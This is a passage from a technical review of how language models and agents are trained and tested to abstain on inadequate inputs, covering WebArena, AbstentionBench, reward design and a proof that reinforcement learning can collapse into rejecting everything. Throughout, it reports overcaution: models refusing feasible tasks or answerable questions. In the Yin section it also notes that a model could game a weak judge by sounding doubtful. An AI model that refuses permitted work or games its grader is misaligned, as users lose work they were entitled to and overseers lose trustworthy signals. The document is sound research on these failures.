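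How often agents asked for clarification depended on both the model and the program around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex program but 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, though they did not test this separately.

Code can catch some specification gaps, such as an unclear target, before the model guesses. If "the old branch" matches three branches, the delete tool can refuse the call and return their names, so the agent can ask the user which one they meant.

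### Agents that build on faulty data

An agent's input may also contain an error from someone else's earlier work. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman give the example of a file that lists all the companies in a stock index in one cell for each date. An agent that expects one company per cell might keep only the first. The resulting table would look normal but follow a single company instead of the index.

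DiscRun-Bench has 10 datasets with real hazards and 33 task variants. Some variants name a hazard in the prompt, and others leave the agent to find it. The benchmark scores separately whether the agent's data are correct and whether its answer mentions the hazards. Agents were good at some kinds of hazard and poor at others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of 19 problems with units but 18 of 19 cases in which the documentation described a different format from the one in the file.

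Chen and Arifuzzaman then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed routine. Before starting, the model wrote a short plan covering its goals, input files and expected outputs. Afterwards, a review step examined the answer and could send it back for another attempt. With this routine, the model reported 90% of relevant hazards, up from 74%. On variants that named no hazard, it reported 74%, up from 57%. The model was therefore already able to give many of the warnings it had missed, and the routine was enough to elicit them.

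The average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, but nearly half of that gain came from more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers. The initial plan accounted for most of the rest, and the review and retry for only about 6%. This fits the AppWorld results, where prompts to look early also produced most of the gain. The routine did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The scoring gives credit for reporting real hazards but doesn't count needless warnings, so it can't show whether the routine causes more false alarms about sound data.

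## Building training examples of adequate and inadequate inputs

The easiest way to get a language model to check its inputs is to ask it to in the prompt. This usually makes the model abstain more often, including on some adequate inputs. Training on examples can reduce both these unnecessary abstentions and failures to abstain on inadequate inputs, if the examples isolate what makes an input inadequate.

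### Why an instruction is not enough

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to carry out on them. A few were impossible, such as finding a shop's phone number on a site that doesn't give one. The prompt included a hint that the agent should stop if it believed the task was impossible. With the hint, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. These are the results with and without it:

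| | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with hint | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| GPT-4, without hint | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| GPT-3.5, with hint | 6.44% | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5, without hint | 6.06% | 8.33% |
| People, with hint | 77.30% | 100% |

The percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible. Without the hint, GPT-4 completed 34 more tasks but correctly abstained on 12 fewer. The gain is small compared with the more than 400 feasible tasks it had rejected with the hint, presumably because an agent of that period would have failed most of them anyway. GPT-3.5 rarely stopped without the hint, so the hint helped that model.

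People given the same hint recognised every impossible task in their sample and still completed most of the others, so the hint itself was not at fault. But it doesn't help a model recognise an impossible task, so if the model is bad at this, the hint mostly makes it more likely to reject any task.

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) reports the same trade-off in Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run locally when documents are confidential. The researchers tested it on 150 Australian legal questions, each paired once with the right passage and once with a passage from an unrelated document. When the prompt asked for a fixed refusal sentence if the passage was insufficient, the model refused 87.3% of the time with the wrong passage, but also 53.2% of the time with the right one. Without that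 instruction, it answered almost every question that came with the right passage, but with the wrong passage it sometimes pointed out that the information was missing and sometimes made up an answer.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They used 1,918 questions, again each with a right and a wrong passage. The preferred response was the correct answer when the passage was right and the refusal when it was wrong.

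| | Instruction only | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the right passage | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Refused with the wrong passage | 87.3% | 99.3% |

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Here both fell, so the model must have become better at telling adequate inputs from inadequate ones. However, it may have learned only to notice when a passage is off topic, because the wrong passages came from random documents.

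### Changing one thing

Training examples are more informative when they come in pairs that differ only in the fault. The builder starts with an input that is adequate for the task, changes one thing that the task depends on, and keeps both versions. Features that the two versions share, such as the patient, the camera or the wording of the question, appear equally often with each label, so the model can't use them to predict the label.

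Developers can make a pair of adequate and inadequate images by blurring a sharp retinal photograph in six increasing steps. Graders then find the step at which the vessels near the centre of the macula stop being visible, because the English screening criteria require them to be visible. If the vessels are visible at step 3 but not at step 4, those two versions form the pair. Steps 1 and 2 are worth keeping as adequate examples, because a check trained only on the original and step 6 could learn to reject any blur.

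In an example where the input is a set of documents, a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires, and the model receives six passages, one of which contains the notice clause. The inadequate version replaces that passage with a different one from the same lease, and the model should say that the notice clause is missing.

In the flight example, the adequate version of the booking database lists one free window seat on flight B. The inadequate version omits that listing, while the request and the tools stay the same. The agent should rebook the traveller in the first version. In the second, it should keep the existing booking and report that flight B has no free window seat. Liu and colleagues used pairs like this to test agents.

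The builder also has to confirm that the change made the input inadequate. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models abstain when they should. They made some of the pairs by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. They rejected another candidate dataset, a modified set of web search queries, because many of the questions were answerable without the accompanying text.

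The examples above can have similar problems. A covering letter might repeat the notice period, or a second table might still list the seat. A simple safeguard is to have a person or a reference program attempt both versions, and to keep the pair only if the attempt succeeds on the adequate version and fails on the inadequate one for the intended reason.

### Cues that give away the label

Even a single change can leave traces that have nothing to do with adequacy, and a model may learn to look for those instead.

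| Pair | Misleading cue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | only the blurred file went through editing software, which altered its noise and compression | process both versions with the same software |
| Missing passage | five passages instead of six | put another passage in its place |
| Deleted record | a gap in the record numbers | delete an irrelevant record from the adequate version |

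In AbstentionBench, the maths problems with the context removed are also shorter than the originals, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to reject short questions. The difference in length matters less when testing models that never trained on the pairs.

In the legal study, the model could recognize an inadequate input by the subject of the passage. Both training and testing used random passages, so the 99.3% refusal rate doesn't show that the model would notice a missing paragraph in the right judgment. Real retrieval errors are likely to be harder to spot, because legal documents share so much wording. When Maniyar and colleagues used ordinary search to retrieve four passages per question, 38.7% came from the wrong document. Those near misses would have made better training examples than random passages.

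A builder can test for cues that give away whether an input is adequate by training a simple classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as file size, number of passages or number of records. If the examples are matched pairs with no such cues, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it is right 80% of the time, the main model could probably use the same shortcut.

### Adequate inputs that look inadequate

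The training data also needs hard positives, which are inputs that are noisy or cluttered but still sufficient. One example is a retinal photograph with a dark corner that doesn't cover anything the diagnosis needs. Another is a booking database full of old cancellations that still contains the one free seat.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) explains why a model can drift towards abstention without such examples. In the paper's system, a searcher collects evidence and a generator either answers the question or abstains. The generator earns a reward of 1 for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient or for abstaining when it is insufficient, and 0 otherwise. Abstaining takes only one right decision, whereas a correct answer requires the generator to accept the evidence and then use it correctly.

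Let p be the chance that the evidence is sufficient, and a the chance that the generator answers correctly from sufficient evidence. Answering earns p × a on average, and abstaining earns 1 − p. Answering is better only when

p > 1/(1 + a).

The generator should answer only when it is at least 77% sure that the evidence is sufficient if a is 0.3, or at least 53% sure if a is 0.9. A weak generator therefore does best by abstaining whenever it is in doubt, so it can learn to abstain before it learns to answer. It may then get too little practice with difficult evidence to improve.

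To make hard positives, the researchers took evidence that was already sufficient and added three distractors, keeping the correct answer the same. To find the distractors, they searched with the original question, removed any passages already in the evidence, and picked from the lower-ranked results among the top 15.

Suppose the training data contains 100 insufficient inputs and 50 sufficient ones with about the same amount of clutter, and the generator answers 60% of the sufficient ones correctly. Rejecting all 150 earns 100 points, and accepting all of them earns 30. With 200 hard positives added, accepting everything earns 150 points, while rejecting everything still earns 100. Park and colleagues proved more generally that, under their assumptions, enough hard positives make the generator's best policy accept harder evidence, and adding more never makes that policy stricter. The proof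 assumes the generator's answering ability stays fixed, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

They also trained Qwen3-8B without the hard positives. Its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, and its score dropped on every one. During training, it also answered fewer of the questions it should have answered. The benchmarks required an answer to every question, so the lower scores reflect worse answers rather than fewer answers. However, the hard positives also added examples to each training update, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of harder data.

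Labels for sufficiency can be wrong too. The training runs mostly counted evidence as sufficient if a passage contained the expected answer word for word. This check misses paraphrases and accepts passages that contain the right words for an unrelated reason. In the lease example, a passage that gives a tenant "30 days" to pay a deposit would count as sufficient for a question about the notice period if the expected answer was also "30 days".

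### How many inadequate examples to include

The share of inadequate examples in training affects how readily a check rejects doubtful inputs. Suppose a certain amount of blur is three times as common among inadequate photographs as among adequate ones. A well-calibrated check trained on equal numbers of each will give a photograph with that much blur a 75% chance of being inadequate, while one trained on a set with only 5% inadequate photographs will give it about 14%. With a rejection threshold of 50%, only the first check rejects the photograph.

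If the share of inadequate inputs is different in use, Bayes' rule gives a correction. Let s be the check's score (its stated chance that the input is inadequate), t the share of inadequate examples in training, and u the share in use. Then

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [u/(1 − u)] / [t/(1 − t)],

and the corrected probability is odds/(1 + odds). For a score of 75%, training on equal halves and a 5% share in use, the odds are 3 × 0.0526 = 0.158, or a probability of about 14%.

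The builder can correct every score this way or move the threshold instead. In the cost example from the first section, rejection became worthwhile at about a 14% chance of inadequacy. That corresponds to a threshold of about 75% on the uncorrected scores of a check trained on equal numbers of adequate and inadequate inputs. If the builder applied the 14% threshold directly to those scores, the check would reject photographs whose features are up to six times as common among adequate inputs as among inadequate ones.

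Training on equal numbers of adequate and inadequate inputs is often sensible. If only 5% of the examples are inadequate, a model can be right 95% of the time by accepting everything, and it sees few inadequate inputs to learn from. The builder can correct for the artificial share of inadequate inputs afterwards.

The correction assumes that adequate and inadequate inputs in use each resemble those in training, and that only their shares differ. It won't help if every inadequate training example lacks a passage but most real failures involve outdated documents. It also needs a score, which a language model that only writes an answer or a refusal doesn't provide. With such a model, the builder has to obtain the probability of a refusal, use a separate check, or change the training mix.

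### What ordinary post-training does to abstention

Most language models are trained in several more stages after learning to predict text, and these stages can change how often they abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version from each stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's output is correct. In the table, "abstained" is how often the model abstained when it should have, and "accuracy" covers answerable questions.

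| | Before post-training | Supervised | Preference | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters: abstained | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 8 billion parameters: accuracy | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| 70 billion parameters: abstained | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 70 billion parameters: accuracy | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Abstention improved on most kinds of question but got worse on questions that lacked necessary context, which is a problem for input checks. The drop was sharp during supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions. Some of the improvement on other questions may have come from Tülu's training data, which included examples from the same source as one of the test sets.

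The last stage lowered abstention by only one or two percentage points. This is weak evidence of harm, especially since the model that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The decline was much larger in models fine-tuned for reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, while DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning version of it, abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the rates were 71% and 43%. Both reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions.

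Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards for definite, correct answers push models to give definite answers even when they shouldn't. This fits their finding that reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. But DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the outputs of a larger model, so its decline can't be attributed to verifiable rewards alone.

A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were justified). Instructions can therefore help, though they didn't remove the underlying weakness.

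### Tracing abstention to single training examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the individual fine-tuning examples that affect abstention most. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

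Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is its loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The function f measures how likely the model is to give abstaining responses to 300 test questions. A positive result predicts that giving the example more weight would increase abstention.

One example with a negative score asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know". The training response compared them confidently. Examples like this seem to teach a model to guess, so deleting them ought to help.

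In practice, deleting such examples or changing their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. What worked was rewriting the responses. The researchers took 64,000 training examples, selected the 1,600 with the highest or lowest scores (2.5%), and replaced their responses with abstentions. They used 80 different wordings so that the model wouldn't depend on one phrase. These are the results for OLMo2-7B:

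| Training data | Abstained when it should | Abstentions that were justified | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| 1,600 random responses rewritten | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| 1,600 highest-scoring rewritten | 59.7% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| 1,600 lowest-scoring rewritten | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

Choosing the examples by influence had a large effect on how often the model abstained but barely changed the share of correct decisions. The published rates imply that rewriting the lowest-scoring examples raised false rejections from about 11% to about 24% of answerable questions. Luo and colleagues describe this drawback as minor, but it could be serious for an input check.

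This looks much more like a lower threshold for abstaining than better judgement. A likely reason is that the rewritten examples showed the model abstaining, with no matching examples in which it should answer. The legal study included both types of example and reduced both kinds of error, although its test was easier and the two studies used different models.

Rewriting more of the data, from 1.25% to 2.5% to 5%, generally had a larger effect. The improvement was greatest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types used to guide the selection. On questions with missing context, the selected examples often worked less well than random ones. Teaching a model to say that nobody knows an answer therefore doesn't reliably teach it to notice that a document is missing. A builder needs examples of the faults that the system will face.

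### Later models

AbstentionBench covers models up to early 2025, and the models Luo and colleagues retrained have at most 7 billion parameters, so neither study can show how the latest training methods affect abstention in leading models. But there is some evidence that newer models still face the trade-off. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, the cautious prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 stop more often in hazardous scenarios but complete fewer safe ones, much as the WebArena hint affected GPT-4 in 2023. The same prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, so builders have to test their particular model on both adequate and inadequate inputs.

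## Designing rewards that do not favour rejecting everything

Fine-tuning shows a model when to abstain, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to learn this from its rewards. The rewards therefore have to make abstaining worthwhile on inadequate inputs without making it the safest response to every input. The usual reward is +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best policy under this reward is sensible, but training doesn't always find it.

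### Why wrong answers should cost something

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests score an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair response that contains made-up facts.

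"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means 9 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target lets one model score best at every target. If the instructions leave it out, the best model depends on the penalty, with higher penalties favouring models that abstain more often.

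Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests. Other researchers have since used the same scores as training rewards. This raises a different problem, because a model in training changes its current behaviour in small steps rather than working out the best policy from the rules.

### Answer everything, nothing, or only some questions

Suppose L is 4.5 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 for answering an easier question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 for answering a harder one.

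| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Reject everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easier questions | 0.225 |

The last policy is the best, but Che and colleagues proved that training can head for total rejection instead. In their analysis, the model answers with probability p, which rises and falls with an internal number v (p = 1/(1 + e^(−v))). If the model has a chance q of being right, the effect of a small change in v on the average reward is

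p × (1 − p) × [q − (1 − q) × L].

The collapse then happens in four steps:

1. The model starts out overconfident. It answers about 88% of all questions, and its internal signal only weakly separates the easier ones from the harder ones.
2. Answering loses 1.475 on average, so training lowers the part of v that all questions share. The answer rate falls on easier questions too.
3. As p falls, so does the factor p × (1 − p). It is 0.106 at an answer rate of 88% and about 0.001 at an answer rate of 0.1%.
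4. The model could still gain by answering the easier questions, but the same factor multiplies the signal that would teach it to do so. At an answer rate of 0.1%, that signal is about 106 times weaker than it was at the start.

In plainer terms, a model that answers one question in a thousand rarely finds out that its answer would have been right.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises from about −1.3 (88% of −1.475) towards 0, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who watches only this curve would think the run is going well.

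### Why the KL term does not prevent this

Most reinforcement learning for language models penalises the model for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where β is a small number that sets the penalty's strength. The divergence is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving a response to the base model's, averaged over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

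Developers often rely on this term to stop a model from drifting into odd behaviour. But because the average runs over the trained model's own responses, an answer that the model has almost stopped giving hardly counts. For the decision to answer or abstain, the effect of a small change in v on the divergence is

p × (1 − p) × (v − v₀),

where v₀ is the base model's value. This contains the same factor as the reward signal, so both fade together. The table shows the two forces on the shared part of v in the running example, with β at 0.01 and a single answer rate for all questions:

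| Answer rate | Push towards rejecting, from the reward | Pull back towards the base model, from the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.156 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.133 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.00065 |
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.00009 |

At an answer rate of 0.1%, the push is still about 17 times as strong as the pull. The pull slowly gains on the push as the answer rate falls, and in theory the two balance at a rate that Che and colleagues put at around one in ten trillion for this β.

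The total KL penalty for rejecting everything is also small. If the base model answers 88% of questions, the penalty is β × log(1/0.12), or about 0.02 per question, while the base model's policy loses about 1.3. Rejecting everything therefore scores better than the base model's policy even after the penalty. In this example, β would have to exceed about 0.6 to reverse that, and typical values are between 0.001 and 0.05.

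Averaging the penalty over the base model's responses instead would help, because the penalty would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero. Training would therefore keep the answer rate above a minimum proportional to β. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, would not help because its signal fades in the same way.

### The three conditions

The proof needs all of these, and within the class of models it covers, removing any one prevents the collapse:

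- **Answering everything loses reward on average.** This holds when the average chance of being right across the training inputs is below L/(1 + L). In the example, the average is 55% and the limit is 82%.
- **Inputs share a limited confidence signal.** If each input had its own separate value of v, training would come close to Chow's rule on every one. The harder questions can drag down the easier ones only because part of v is common to both.
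- **Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.**

A builder can try to keep the first condition from holding by changing the training mix or the penalty, L. If L is 4.5, answering everything earns a positive average reward only when more than 88% of the questions are of the easier kind, compared with 43% if L is 1. Hard positives also raise the average once the model can answer them. But a model learns little about checking inputs if it sees very few inadequate ones, so changing the mix alone is an awkward remedy when the penalty is high.

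Difficult material easily meets the first condition. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that scores answers with L = 1. At its launch in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, so the rest would have done at least as well by rejecting every question.

### Group normalisation changes the penalty

A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and turns their rewards into advantages:

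advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, its reward is 1 and its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its reward is −4.5 and its advantage is −2.65. The size of the penalty cancels out for any L.

When the model answers so rarely that few groups contain more than one answer, the normalised signal penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. If the model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, the intended reward for answering is −0.65 on average, but at low answer rates the normalised signal encourages the model to answer.

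At higher answer rates, the intended penalty still discourages answering such a question. The two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size, so for questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, how often it answers depends on the group size rather than on L. If all questions in the running example shared one answer rate, the model would also stall at a low rate instead of approaching zero, because its average chance of being right, 55%, falls in that range.

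When all the responses in a group abstain, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model answers only 0.1% of the time, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. Some developers discard these groups and sample more, but Che and colleagues show that this leaves the average reward signal per sampled response unchanged. It only concentrates the signal into fewer steps, each of which takes more compute.

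### The collapse in real models

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on short factual questions with L set to 4.5. For 80% of the training questions, the model's accuracy was 15% to 35%, and for the other 20% it was at least 90%. The first word of each response had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of an answer. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out group normalisation as the cause.

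In all three runs, on 500 separate questions that the model could reliably answer correctly, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time on average throughout training.

A control run isolated the cause by removing the reward signal from the hard questions while keeping the same questions, random draws and KL term. The median probability of answering the known questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions. At the end of the main runs, the reward signal on a fixed test batch was zero and the KL signal was below 10⁻⁹. In the control, the reward signal at the same step had a size of 108.

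The larger Qwen2.5-7B was more cautious at the start. When refusing was an option, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It too collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and by the end its median answer probability was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. Under the theory, such a recovery is possible but can come extremely late. This was a single run, and if training had stopped at 5,000 steps, the model would have answered almost nothing.

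The experiments used a training mix built to satisfy the first condition, a single family of models, and one fixed point at which the model could refuse. They therefore show that the collapse can happen in a real model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, where a model can refuse in its own words at any point.

### Reporting a probability instead of abstaining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model always answers, and it also reports the probability c that its answer is right. The reward is

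α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 30% costs 0.21 on average and reporting 90% costs 0.57.

The system abstains only in deployment, when c is below the threshold (82% when L is 4.5). If errors later become more harmful, the builder can raise the threshold without retraining.

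This avoids the collapse because the signal on the reported probability is 2 × (q − c), where q is the model's actual chance of being right and c is the probability it reports. No factor in the signal shrinks as the model becomes more cautious. If the model reports 0% on a question it gets right 90% of the time, the signal pushes the report upwards with a strength of 1.8.

The first term, the reward for correctness, is also necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it tries and reports 30%, but nothing if it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports 0%. Che and colleagues recommend setting α above 1 and used 2. In the 1.5B model, the share of well-known questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy and calibration also improved. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached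 98%. A small added component read the probability from the model's internal state, so these runs don't show whether a probability the model writes out would work as well.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already tested written probabilities in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a reward equivalent to α = 1. They proved that this reward favours both giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting an honest probability. Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported probability of 0% earns 0.

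Their training data suits an input check. Each question needed two particular paragraphs. The researchers kept both for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. They used no KL term and did not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

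| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The training-task figures come from questions with both paragraphs present, so they don't measure how well the model detected missing paragraphs. On unfamiliar tasks, the stated probabilities were still off by about 21 points on average, so a threshold that works on one task may fail on another.

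A single probability also leaves out the reason for the doubt, so it can't show whether to retake a photograph or ask for a second opinion. Agents pose another difficulty because "always answer" means always carrying out the action during training, which is acceptable in a simulator. In use, the agent would have to state its probability after choosing the action but before executing it.

### Where three-valued rewards have worked

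In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards of +1, −1 and 0, and the models gave fewer wrong answers without rejecting questions indiscriminately. They also trained versions with only two rewards, which treated abstaining as an error. The table shows one of their better results and their most cautious one. CRAG and MuSiQue are sets of factual questions, and those in MuSiQue require several steps of reasoning.

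| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG, with retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue, no documents** | | | |
| Before training | 7.9% | 76.7% | 15.4% |
| Two-valued reward | 13.2% | 84.8% | 2.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 3.6% | 5.3% | 91.1% |

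On CRAG, the three-valued reward produced 3.7 points fewer right answers than the two-valued one but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is preferable for most uses. The pressure towards collapse was also much weaker. With L at 1, the threshold is 50%, and there is no larger penalty for group normalisation to cancel. The untrained model got 53% of its attempts right, so answering everything did not lose reward on average, at least on the test questions.

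On MuSiQue, answering everything does lose heavily, and the trained model abstained 91% of the time. Much of this abstention was justified because the model knew few of the answers. But it gave less than half as many right answers as before training, which looks like a milder form of the dragging effect.

The training records are evidence against a general increase in rejection. As training went on, the model abstained less often in groups where at least one response was right, and more often in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. It was therefore learning to treat the two kinds of question differently, unlike the collapsed models.

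*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining ignores how hard each question is. It replaces this with a reward that falls from +1 when all attempts at a question fail to −1 when all succeed. The reward is 0 at a 50% success rate, which suggests that it falls linearly. If so, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the success rate is above 50%, but the gap between the two is twice as large as with the fixed reward.

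*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed positive reward. The builder tunes this reward to set how often the model stops. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.6 for stopping makes it worthwhile to continue only when the chance of success is above 60%. The paper leaves the choice to stop out of the KL term because the base model never makes that choice, so the divergence would be undefined.

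### Rewarding the reason for abstaining

All of these rewards depend on whether the answer is right. When a builder knows which training inputs are inadequate, the reward can depend directly on whether the input is adequate. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this for questions with missing or contradictory premises, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
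|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, plus 0.7 for identifying the problem |

A separate language model judges whether the response identifies the problem correctly. About 70% of the training questions were answerable, so a model that always abstained would lose between 0.40 and 0.61 per question, while one that always answered could not score below zero. The reward therefore removes the first condition for collapse and makes always abstaining worse than always answering.

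The reward also makes a good explanation valuable. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a question if it is answerable. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering only if a premise is likely enough to be missing. The threshold is 60% if the model can identify what is missing and 83% if it can't. This difference makes sense for an input check, because a rejection with the right reason tells the user what to supply.

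Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model abstained on unanswerable questions about as well as much larger ones and kept its performance on answerable ones. The model had first learned to abstain by training on 4,600 worked examples, so reinforcement learning did not have to discover the behaviour. But the reward does not penalise wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not discourage the model from answering when the input is fine but the problem is too hard for it.

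Yin (2026) applied a similar idea to a task closer to an agent's work in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*. Yin prompted a 14-billion-parameter model to act on an analysis, without inviting it to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Some analyses had flaws, such as a survey that ignored the people who did not reply. Yin trained the model on examples, then with a reward that deducted a point for rejecting a sound claim.

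| | Correctly refused flawed claims | Wrongly refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| After training | 100% | 1.1% |
| Same training with claims and answers mismatched | 5% | 91.1% |

The last row is a useful control, in which training that mentioned refusal but did not validly teach when to refuse produced a model that rejected nearly everything.

These results are weak evidence about the reward, however. The model already refused all 40 flawed claims after the examples alone, so reinforcement learning could not improve on that. Only 5 of the 281 sound claims were of a kind held out from training. Other language models judged the responses, and the automatic judge used for the reward was unreliable. It marked 56% of the mismatched model's responses to flawed claims as correct, compared with 5% in the more careful ratings. A model could exploit such a judge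 by learning to sound doubtful.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters only to answer correctly, then fitted a small classifier, called a probe, that uses the model's internal state to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The system withholds answers with low estimates.

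They compared the probe with three ways of teaching abstention, setting its threshold each time so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The probe's error rate on the answered questions averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of the other two methods. The probe did better than the three-valued reward in 17 of 27 comparisons, so that lead is modest.

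The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions wrong on which the models trained with the three-valued reward abstained. An existing method that samples several answers and measures their agreement did about as well on the original model, at 84.6%. The advantage of the training came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training also provides.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to control how often models abstained by changing the reward for abstaining. When that reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little consistent difference. Group normalisation is a likely reason. In a group of five with one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 whether its reward is 0.1 or 1 point higher than theirs.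 A builder who needs a model to answer a particular share of questions would do better to adjust a threshold after training.

Accuracy training often weakened the models' own signs of confidence, so the probe needs refitting after each round of training. Zhang and colleagues did not test agent tasks or questions with retrieved documents, and they left out questions on which any compared method gave an invalid response.

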